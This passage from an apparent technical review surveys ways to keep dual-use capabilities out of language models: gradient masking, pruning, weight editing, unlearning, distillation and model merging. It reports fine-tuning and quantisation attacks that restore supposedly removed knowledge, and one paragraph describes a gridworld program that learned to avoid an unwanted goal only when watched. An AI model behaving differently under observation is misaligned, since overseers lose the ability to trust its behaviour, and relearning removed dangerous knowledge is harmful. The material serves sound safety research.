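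| Forgotten topic (a deadline or time limit) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Core topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The ratio of 0.61 for the removed topic is close to the 0.65 that the filtered model reached without training on any stories labelled with that topic. Both ratios are this high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline, such as grammar and the vocabulary of children's books, also appears in other stories. Switching off a module also changed the stories the model wrote. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

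### Four dual-use subjects

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. GRAM again nearly matched filtering, both on general text and on the subjects kept and removed. With the virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology.

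A simpler method did about as well. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained a separate low-rank adapter for each subject. These adapters are small additions to the weights, of the kind used in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The frozen model never trains on the dual-use text, so leaving out a subject's adapter leaves out the training on that subject. However, performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active.

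In a test with models of 400 million weights, GRAM also did much better than filtering and the adapters when the researchers removed half the labels. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, and their average compute ratio on the forgotten subjects was 0.85. With GRAM, every module could learn from unlabelled text, and the ratio was 0.60. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, though they haven't tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results here.

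### Larger models and attempts at recovery

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and compared versions that kept only general knowledge and virology. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on the forgotten subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language from any text, so they lose little when a subject is missing, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which general text can't supply.

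This trend is some evidence against the cautious version of the claim, that nobody can separate capabilities at frontier scale with existing methods, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. The retained virology score also rose unexpectedly at 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, so it isn't evidence that GRAM retains subjects better in larger models.

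To test whether the removal lasted, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from every forgotten subject, going over this text up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. Resistance increased with model size, but part of the increase probably comes from keeping the attack the same size while the models and their training data grew. The 0.5 million tokens were about a fifth of the text originally used for each subject in the smallest models and about 0.2% in the largest.

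Roland and colleagues describe this attacker as limited and expect at least partial recovery with much more data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many as this attacker used. Nobody has published a test of GRAM against an attack of that size. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to share another weakness of filtering, that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt.

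### From subjects to skills

All the scores for masking and GRAM depend on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the GRAM research for a general audience, acknowledges that the experiments don't measure performance on real tasks. A model that predicts cybersecurity papers badly might still be able to break into a server if its general knowledge of programming is good enough. The 800-million-weight models were too small to test this. Anthropic also hasn't tried GRAM at frontier scale or in any of its Claude models, and says it may never use it in them. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation.

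Switching off the cybersecurity module also removes knowledge that defenders need, because the module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. To keep that knowledge, a developer would have to separate text about attacks from text about repairs, as they would when filtering training data. Absorption makes missing labels less harmful, but it might also cause knowledge needed for repairs to end up in the module with similar knowledge about attacks, so that switching off the module removes both.

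Neighbouring subjects show signs of such drift. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used selective gradient masking to vary how entangled biology was with other subjects. Inside their models, medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved slightly away from the remaining subjects, although the training had treated all these subjects alike. The researchers suspect that absorption caused this. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

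Skills such as deception and planning are even harder to label because they aren't subjects. A history of espionage is about deception, but a model could also learn to deceive from novels, negotiations and advice on breaking bad news, all of which involve predicting what another person will believe. Planning appears in recipes, proofs and computer programs. If a developer routed all this text to one module, deleting the module would remove much of what makes the model useful. Labelling only some of this text might be enough if absorption gathered the rest of the skill, as it gathered "Oregon" with "California", but nobody has shown this for such a broad skill. Cloud and colleagues call the choice of data for localising broad capabilities an open problem.

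Researchers separated two behaviours in a very simple world. A program moved around a grid of 25 squares, where it could reach a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. The program contained two small networks, one for each goal. When a label showed which square the program had reached, only the matching network learned. Afterwards, the researchers used the diamond network alone. With labels available for 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many. Ordinary training with rewards taught the program to avoid the ghost when someone could check and to seek it out otherwise.

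The labels in this experiment described what the program did, not the subject of a text, so they are closer to the labels a developer would need to confine deception. But the experiment separated two goals from each other, not a skill from the program's other abilities. Both networks had to learn to find their way around the grid, and deleting one left that skill intact in the other. Labels were also missing at random, so the labelled cases resembled the unlabelled ones. A developer could label only the deceptions that somebody had noticed, and the unnoticed ones may be different enough to escape absorption.

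## Removing a capability from a trained model

Filtering and gradient masking help only developers who use them during pretraining. A developer who starts with a finished model has to change weights already trained on both wanted and unwanted data. How much this harms the wanted capabilities depends partly on how the network stores what it has learned.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is anything that a network represents internally, such as a topic or the tense of a verb. A layer with two units outputs two numbers, so its state at any moment is a point in a plane. It could represent two features by giving each its own unit. It can also represent three, by giving each a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

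A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers can read a feature by measuring how far the state lies along that feature's direction. If only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, so a unit that ignores negative values responds to B alone. If B and C are both present, the state is their sum, (−1, 0), and each has a reading of 0.5, which is weaker but still correct.

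Researchers call this arrangement superposition. *On the creation of narrow AI* discusses the superposition hypothesis, which is that real networks use superposition because they need to represent more features than they have units.

Suppose a developer removes A by deleting its direction, setting the first coordinate to zero. B becomes (0, 0.87) and C becomes (0, −0.87). Both have shrunk to 87% of their original length, and they now point in opposite directions. The developer wanted to remove only A, but the network can no longer distinguish B and C occurring together from neither occurring, because the two cancel out.

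Real layers have thousands of units, and two random directions in such a large space are almost at right angles. With 4,096 units, deleting one direction leaves more than 99.9% of the length of a typical unrelated feature. But a capability probably uses many features, and deleting 1,000 random directions would leave about √(1 − 1,000/4,096), or 87%, the same share as in the plane. Related features could lose more, because some studies have found that features with similar functions have similar directions.

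Even features that don't overlap are hard to remove if they don't line up with the units. Suppose two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to both units. Deleting the direction of one feature leaves the other intact, but switching off a unit cuts both to 71% of their length and leaves them on the same line. A developer who can find the right directions may therefore be able to remove a feature that can't be removed by switching off whole units.

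### Pruning

Pruning means deleting whole units or other parts of a network. *On the creation of narrow AI* tested it on small networks that had learned two composite skills from the artificial parity task. The skills used different bits of the input, so neither depended on the other. The researchers chose one skill to keep, measured how much switching off each unit changed the loss on that skill, and deleted the units with the smallest effect.

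The wanted skill deteriorated quickly, although a little retraining restored it. Even when the researchers deleted as many units as the wanted skill could withstand, brief retraining often partly restored the unwanted skill too. That retraining was too short to teach a composite skill from scratch, so these networks must have kept some of what they had learned.

Entanglement varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In some of them, the same pruning robustly removed the unwanted skill. Since the task was the same for every network, the entanglement in the others came from chance in training rather than from the skills themselves.

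The researchers could also reduce the entanglement. They trained a network further on the wanted skill alone and added a penalty to the loss:

λ × (sum over all units of √(sum of the unit's squared weights))

For example, a unit with two weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ. The penalty pushes a unit toward zero as hard when its weights are small as when they are large, so it can push a useless unit all the way to zero. After this treatment, the researchers could delete more units and couldn't restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The two skills separated cleanly, but they had nothing in common.

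The results for language models were less encouraging. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code, and then retrained it. This took less data than training a small model from scratch. But after a moderate amount of retraining, choosing the units at random worked as well as choosing them by importance. The model apparently has no separate group of Python units, or at least none that this method could find. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the models may have kept most of their other abilities.

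### Separating recall from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights instead of units. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to the weights in a direction it uses for that passage greatly raises the loss on the passage but hardly affects other text, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat in that direction. The average loss curves more in directions the model uses for many texts.

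The researchers split each weight matrix W into simple components:

W = sum of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

Each component turns an input pattern v_j into an output pattern u_i, with strength C_ij. Its average curvature is roughly λ_i × μ_j, where λ_i is how strongly the loss responds to u_i and μ_j is how strongly v_j appears in the layer's inputs. In three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

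Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training data word for word, and afterwards it could recite 3.4%. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
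| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recall and reasoning are therefore at least partly separable, even though ordinary training produces them together. The edit damaged arithmetic more than Merullo and colleagues would have expected, given its apparent similarity to logic. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculated them with rarely used directions.

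This gives a developer little control over which subjects the model loses, because the edit removed rare knowledge of every kind. Accuracy on the least common facts, such as who runs a given company, fell by 78%, while accuracy on very common ones hardly changed. An edited coding assistant might lose the details of an obscure vulnerability, but it would also lose obscure facts it needs for repairs and keep the reasoning that could help it find a new attack.

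### Gradient ascent and misdirection

Most unlearning methods need examples of what the model should lose. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

new weight = old weight + step size × gradient of the forget loss

The trouble is that this loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, the loss is already 6.9, but the method can still raise it by pushing the probability to 0.0001, and so on until the model is useless. Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain set and minimise

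−(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

A larger α protects the wanted abilities more but makes the model forget less. Weighted gradient ascent also multiplies the loss on each forget token by a power of the token's probability p. With p^0.1, the multiplier is 0.93 when p is 0.5 and 0.50 when p is 0.001, so the method concentrates on tokens to which the model still assigns a high probability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u. Let h(x) be the layer's activations for a text x, and h₀(x) the activations before unlearning. For a forget text f and a retain text r, RMU minimises

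‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a meaningless target of size c, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second keeps the activations for wanted text near their original values. Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a definite target, so it stops pushing the activations once they reach it.

The version of RMU that Wybitul and colleagues used changes only some of the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. It leaves all later layers unchanged, including anything they have learned about the unwanted subject.

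### A direct test of entanglement

If wanted and unwanted text produce similar activations, the two terms of RMU pull the same weights in opposite directions. Researchers have long suspected that because of this entanglement, unlearning also damages wanted capabilities. Earlier studies tested this only indirectly, by varying the data or the unlearning algorithm. Wybitul and colleagues kept those fixed and varied the model.

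The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text, with biology as the unwanted subject. To vary entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns about a subject to reserved weights. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They didn't delete the reserved weights afterwards or give the unlearning algorithms any information about them.

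To measure entanglement, they took 1,024 passages from each group of subjects and averaged the model's final-layer activations over each passage to get one point per passage. They used three statistical measures to compare the biology points with the points for unrelated subjects. By all three measures, the two sets moved farther apart as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60% masking. The models fell into two groups, one on each side of this jump.

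The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Two were weighted gradient ascent and RMU. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains the model on the retain set while pushing its weights as far as possible from their original values:

(retain loss) − λ × √(average squared change in the weights)

This formula has no term for the forget set. The model forgets biology because its weights move away from their original values and only the retained subjects constrain that movement.

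For each method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds each. Once unlearning had raised a model's loss on biology by 0.4, they measured how much it had raised the loss on other subjects. The table shows how much smaller this second increase was for the most disentangled models than for the model without masking. Neighbouring subjects are medicine, chemistry and the environment, which the researchers left out of the unlearning data.

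| Method | Unrelated subjects | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times less | about 4 times less |
| RMU | about 4 times less | no clear difference |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times less | less, but with overlapping error ranges |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models separated into the same two groups as before. With weight divergence, the error ranges overlapped for unrelated subjects too. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence to begin with, so a fourfold reduction makes little practical difference. The RMU results also included an exception, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the heavily masked ones.

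Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology in known weights, so part of the improvement could come from where the knowledge is stored rather than from how much structure it shares with other subjects. It also trains the model to work without those weights, so an unlearning method that mainly damaged them would do little harm elsewhere.

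The heavily masked models probably also knew less biology at the start, as in the earlier masking experiment. Wybitul and colleagues allowed for different starting points by measuring changes in loss, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew less.

Each level of masking also had only one model, and the five seeds varied only the unlearning. Repeating the pretraining as well would help, since entanglement in the parity networks depended heavily on the starting weights. Still, the results pointed in the same direction across three quite different methods, so entanglement is likely one cause of the damage. If so, a developer could prepare a model for unlearning during pretraining, but this wouldn't help with models that already exist.

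### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (*PreUnlearn*, 2026) measured collateral damage at different distances from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They applied gradient ascent and two gentler algorithms to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the damage to the forget set, to other passages on the same topic, and to passages on other topics.

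In every combination of model and algorithm, the damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest, though still present, on other topics. Gradient ascent on the Llama model multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88 respectively. The increase on other topics was more than half the increase on the forget set.

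This was gradient ascent without a retain term, so severe damage is unsurprising. The other two algorithms did much less damage but also caused much less forgetting, multiplying perplexity on the forget set by at most 1.65.

Perplexity also exaggerates how much knowledge the model lost. For gradient ascent on Llama, the researchers also tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics, the same order as for perplexity. Gradient ascent had made the model much worse at predicting the passages in the forget set, but the model still answered 52% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 61% before.

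Su and colleagues trained programs to estimate the damage from features of the texts alone, such as how similar the forget set was to the text they wanted to protect. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best program's estimates accounted for 71% of the variation in damage on a topic left out of its training. A developer could use such a program to reject a risky forget set before unlearning. As with filtering, though, text about attacks would closely resemble the text about repairs that the developer wants to protect.

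### Methods for closely related subjects

Some newer methods aim at exactly this case. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, modified RMU so that it pushes hardest on the parts of a layer most specific to the forget set. Let v_f and v_r be a unit's average activation on forget and retain text. The unit's importance is approximately

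ln(1 + v_f / v_r)

SRMU gives a score of 1.61 to a unit that is four times as active on forget text as on retain text, and 0.69 to a unit that is equally active on both. It therefore disturbs shared units less, but still disturbs them.

The researchers tested it on Zephyr 7B, an open language model, with the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They first took the retain set from Wikipedia. They then took it from the same subject as the forget set, which made the two sets much harder to separate. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25%.

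| Method | Retain set | MMLU | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 |
| RMU | Wikipedia | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| SRMU | Wikipedia | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| RMU | Same subject | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| Adaptive RMU | Same subject | 51.2 | 49.3 | 37.7 |
| SRMU | Same subject | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

With Wikipedia as the retain set, both methods brought the model close to guessing with little loss of general ability. With a retain set from the same subject as the material being removed, the model forgot less and lost more general ability under every method. SRMU was clearly the best of the three in biology. In cybersecurity it beat adaptive RMU, an existing variant, by only 0.6 points, and the model kept about three fifths of its original lead over guessing.

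Chen and colleagues describe SRMU as effective under high entanglement, which is fair compared with RMU. The comparison between the two retain sets matters more to a developer, and it shows a larger loss from entanglement than the gain from using SRMU instead of RMU. The general exam also can't show whether the model kept the harmless biology and security knowledge closest to what it lost.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method that divides the retain set into closely related and less related examples. If the model is to forget one kind of flower, for example, the closely related examples are images of other flowers. The first stage raises the loss on the forget set while keeping performance on the less related examples steady. The second stage restores performance on the closely related examples, leaving out the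 part of each training step that would change the average loss on the forget set.

They found that holding the average steady wasn't enough. Imagine four forget examples, each with a loss of 3. Repairing the related examples might change these losses to 0.1, 0.1, 5.9 and 5.9. The average is still 3, but the model now gets half of the examples right again. The researchers therefore add a penalty for changes in the whole distribution of losses. With the losses sorted from smallest to largest, its basic measure is

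√(average of (new loss − old loss)²)

which is 2.9 in this example instead of 0. They report that the full method outperforms earlier ones on tasks that mostly involve forgetting one subclass of a larger class. The failure that led to the penalty is as informative as the improvement. Restoring a wanted ability can bring back part of a closely related unwanted one, even when the developer is monitoring the average loss.

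### Removal or suppression

A low score on the forget set doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines full removal with a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, an unlearning method that fully removed the date would produce the same distribution of possible weights as it does now. Mathematically, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the founding date would be zero.

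Nobody can calculate whether a large model still contains the information it was made to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger tested this indirectly. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on some of them, and checked whether it could answer questions about the rest. The model couldn't work out the remaining facts from the ones it was retrained on, since knowing when one organisation was founded doesn't reveal when another was. If it could answer questions about them again, it must still have had that information after unlearning.

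"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested a version of gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. For facts from pretraining, the treated models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same further training, so most of the knowledge had survived. The 88% figure slightly overstates how much, because some correct answers come from guessing. For example, if the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, 88% of that would be 52.8%, which is about 79% of the original model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

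When Deeb and Roger unlearned so aggressively that the model lost much of the knowledge it was meant to keep, the supposedly forgotten facts still largely came back. The need to protect other abilities therefore didn't explain why unlearning failed. Invented birthdays that the model had learned only in fine-tuning were easier to remove with two of the three methods, so tests that first teach a model new facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

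Deeb and Roger's test works only for facts that can't be guessed from each other. They note that it can't measure whether a skill such as programming has been removed, because practice on some examples helps with others. The test therefore gives evidence of what a model knows about particular vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence of its general ability to exploit them.

Unlearning probably tends to suppress knowledge rather than erase it because suppression is the smallest change that satisfies the loss. Breaking one link between the stored fact and the output can be enough to make a model answer wrongly, and the method doesn't require erasing the rest. Unlearning is also very short compared with pretraining. Wybitul and colleagues pretrained their models for 9,689 steps and ran each unlearning method for at most 100.

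Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) cite studies in which supposedly forgotten knowledge reappeared when the model was questioned differently, trained a little further, or even quantised, which means rounding its weights to save memory. Companies routinely quantise models, so they could restore the knowledge by accident. In direct comparisons, masking and thorough filtering have both proved far more durable than unlearning.

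Weight divergence regularisation is meant to make removal more durable by moving the weights far from their old values. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, it did about a hundred times as much damage to wanted knowledge as RMU. They didn't test durability, so the result doesn't establish a trade-off between durability and damage, but it suggests that the least damaging methods do little damage partly because they leave so much of the original model in place.

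### Distillation after unlearning

If unlearning fixes a model's outputs but leaves knowledge in its weights, a developer can keep the outputs and replace the weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) does this with distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher here is a model after unlearning. For each token, the student minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

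sum over possible tokens of p × ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives both 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08. It falls to zero when they agree.

A student model that starts with random weights can learn only what appears in the teacher's outputs, so it can't learn suppressed knowledge that the teacher never uses. But the student also has to learn everything the developer wants to keep, which means training a new model.

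A cheaper version called UNDO starts from a copy of the unlearned model and adds noise to its weights before distillation. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but also more of the wanted knowledge, so repairing the model takes longer. The researchers score robustness as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the unwanted subject after an attempt to restore it. Suppose such an attempt brings the unlearned model back to 60%, a model trained on filtered data to 30%, and the UNDO model to 36%. The score is then 0.8, which means that UNDO has closed 80% of the gap between ordinary unlearning and filtering. The researchers measure the cost as a share of the training steps that the filtered model needed, and find that a developer can buy more robustness with more computation.

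Even a modest share of a frontier model's original training would be very expensive. Distilling an unlearned model may still appeal to a company that would otherwise have to filter its whole corpus and start again, because unlearning needs only a sample of the unwanted material. Pruning needed less data than distillation to produce a small Python model because it reuses the old weights. The drawback is that any hidden knowledge is in those weights.

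Distillation can turn suppression into something closer to removal, but it doesn't separate the skill of repairing software from the skill of attacking it. If unlearning has damaged the assistant's ability to repair software, the student will learn the damaged version. The student can also learn parts of an attack if the teacher still reveals them when it explains a repair.

### What unlearning should preserve

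Researchers also disagree about what counts as successful unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve the term for removing the influence of particular training data, called the forget set. The unlearned model should be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on all the training data except the forget set. Because training involves randomness, the comparison is between distributions of possible models, not between two sets of weights.

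Under this definition, unlearning must sometimes remove wanted abilities. The paper's example is a company that trains a model on mathematical solutions copied without permission from another company's model, which makes it better at mathematics in general. If the company then has to make the model unlearn the solutions, the model must stop reproducing them and also lose any general skill it gained from them, unless the remaining data would have taught the same skill.

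The definition can also require a model to keep unwanted abilities. A developer might make a model unlearn a set of documents about attacks. If a model trained without those documents could still work out the attacks from programming manuals, the unlearned model should be able to as well, so it would meet the definition and still be dangerous.

Many safety researchers use "unlearning" to mean removing a dangerous capability, whatever data it came from. Yoon, Jun and No accept that this goal is worthwhile, but say it depends on a policy about what a model should do and needs a different name. They also discuss the objection that retraining a large model for comparison is usually too expensive. They reply that a developer can use a smaller model or another stated substitute, and that a goal doesn't change just because it is hard to test.

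Defining unlearning as matching a model trained without the unwanted data sets the wrong goal for a developer who wants to choose a model's abilities, but it provides a useful baseline. Suppose a coding assistant repairs 80% of flaws before unlearning a set of attack documents and 65% afterwards, while a model trained without those documents repairs 72%. Eight of the 15 lost percentage points then reflect what the documents contributed to the model's repair skill. The other seven are damage from the unlearning method, which a better method might avoid.

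Filtering would lose those eight points too, because a filtered model never learns from the documents. To keep them, a developer would need a method that removes the ability to exploit flaws but preserves what the model learned about repairs from the same documents. Yoon, Jun and No would call this editing or suppression, however well it worked. But if determined attempts to restore the exploit skill failed, the result would still be a counterexample to the claim that the two skills can't be separated.

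## Assembling a system from separately trained parts

Filtering, masking and unlearning are all meant to keep one capability out of a model that learns many others. A developer could instead train a separate system for each wanted skill and join the results. If no part learned the unwanted skill, there would be nothing to remove. This requires parts that are narrow but good, and that work together once joined.

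### Specialists without general ability

Some narrow systems are extremely good at one task. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it can't hold a conversation or write a program. The chess engine Stockfish plays far better than any person and does nothing else.

Both tasks are easy to separate from everything else because a system can learn them without text about other subjects. The input always has the same form, a string of letters for a protein or a position on 64 squares for chess. Results are easy to score, since a program can measure how far each predicted atom is from its real place, and the rules of chess determine who won. Data is also plentiful. Laboratories had published well over 100,000 protein structures by 2020, and a chess engine can play as many games against itself as its developers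 have the computing power to run.

Driving is a less well-defined task than chess. The input comes from a fixed set of sensors, and human drivers supply a lot of data, but a good drive is harder to score than a game. A car may also meet a handwritten sign or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Companies deal with this partly by limiting where their cars drive, which narrows the task.

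A coding assistant has plenty of training data, but its users can ask for almost anything in ordinary language, and no program can check that a code fix is safe against every attack. *On the creation of narrow AI* observes that the best systems at mathematics and coding are general. Developers who want a specialist in such a field usually fine-tune a general model, so the specialist starts with broad knowledge.

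### Adding and subtracting weights

If several specialists come from the same general model, the simplest way to join them is to add up what each one learned. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − original weights

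To combine two skills, the developer adds both task vectors to the original weights, usually after multiplying them by a scaling factor. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 after training on code and 0.48 after training on medicine. With a factor of 1, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02, or 0.51. Merging takes no further training, and the merged model is no larger than the original.

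Early results were promising. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of an image model on each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs. A model with two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two fine-tuned copies, and the best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

Subtracting a task vector should remove a skill. In the largest image model, this cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text. These scores don't measure how durable the changes are, so they can't show whether the skills were removed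 or only suppressed.

Later studies found that adding skills often fails. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged specialists in eight language tasks, using eight base models and five merging methods. Average losses ranged from 13% to 66% of the specialists' accuracy. They also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists built on another model, and only one group stayed within 10% of its original performance.

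The losses depended much more on the tasks than on the merging method. When the researchers simply averaged the specialists built on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%. But accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

One might expect trouble when two tasks push the same weights in opposite directions, but Cao and colleagues found that such conflicts hardly predicted the losses. Differences between the specialists' internal activations predicted them much better. If two specialists produce activations a distance Δ apart for the same input, even a merged model exactly halfway between them is Δ/2 away from each. With more specialists the best compromise can be worse. Three at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of Δ are each about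 0.58Δ from its centre. Cao and colleagues give the general limit on the squared distance as

Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

where d is the number of dimensions. This gives Δ²/4 for the pair on a line and Δ²/3 for the triangle. The limit concerns activations, so it doesn't determine how much accuracy a merged model loses.

Merging more accurate specialists can also produce a less accurate model. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that image specialists reached 88.4% accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0% after 2,048. But with three common merging methods, merging the less-trained specialists gave a model about 3% more accurate than merging the better ones. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) found that even with the most advanced methods it tried, performance stopped improving after at most six models were merged.

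These experiments mostly used specialists with distinct tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead merged publicly available models whose training goals overlapped or conflicted. Only simple task arithmetic reliably beat both the original model and every individual part, generally by less than 1%. But beating every part's average score is harder than preserving each part's skill, so this result is weaker evidence about whether a system can be assembled from chosen skills.

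### Interference that a test can miss

A developer also needs to know whether two merged skills have affected each other. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, predict what a merged model would do if the two changes simply added up, then compare this with what it does. For each possible next token, the predicted probability is proportional to

p₁ × p₂ / p₀

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p₁ and p₂ are those of the two specialists. Suppose the original model is evenly split between two tokens. One specialist gives the first token a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. The formula predicts that the merged model will be evenly split again. If it gives the first token 0.7, the two skills have interacted. The researchers average this interaction over many prompts and merging strengths, and divide it by how far merging moved the model from the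 original.

In a model with 1.5 billion weights, code training interacted more with safety training than with mathematics training. The difference was 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. A developer who tested the merged model only on mathematics would conclude that both pairs combined equally well.

The wording around a prompt mattered even more. On 60 public programming prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. Putting the same prompts in the instruction format used for fine-tuning reduced it to 0.3, while a chat format that the specialists had never trained on raised it to 12.5. Developers usually test models in a familiar format, where this interference is hardest to see.

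It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. Tests that ran the model's programs didn't reliably show the difference between the pairs, so the interference may be real but too weak to spoil most programs. Zhu and colleagues also cite a companion study, according to which the ratio fell to 0.3 because of its denominator rather than a change in the interaction itself.

### Experts trained apart

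A developer can keep specialists side by side instead of blending them into one set of weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. Companies normally train the experts and the router together. GRAM also trains its modules together, in a single run.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, train the experts apart, so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. They start with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then does the following:

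1. Copy the public model's feed-forward networks, the networks of hidden units that follow attention in each layer.
2. Put the copy beside the original as a second expert, and freeze the original expert and the attention layers.
3. Train the copy on 50 billion tokens of private data, together with a short list of numbers that tells the router which text suits this expert.

To assemble the final model, the developer puts all the experts beside the public one and stacks their lists of numbers to form the router. The experts never train together, but each has learned to work with the same frozen model. The assembled model's average score was 46.7, compared with 38.8 when the researchers left out this training with the frozen model. A little extra training of the router on public data raised the score to 47.8.

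The table compares the four-expert version with its parts and with models trained jointly on everything. It leaves out a specialist in educational text.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
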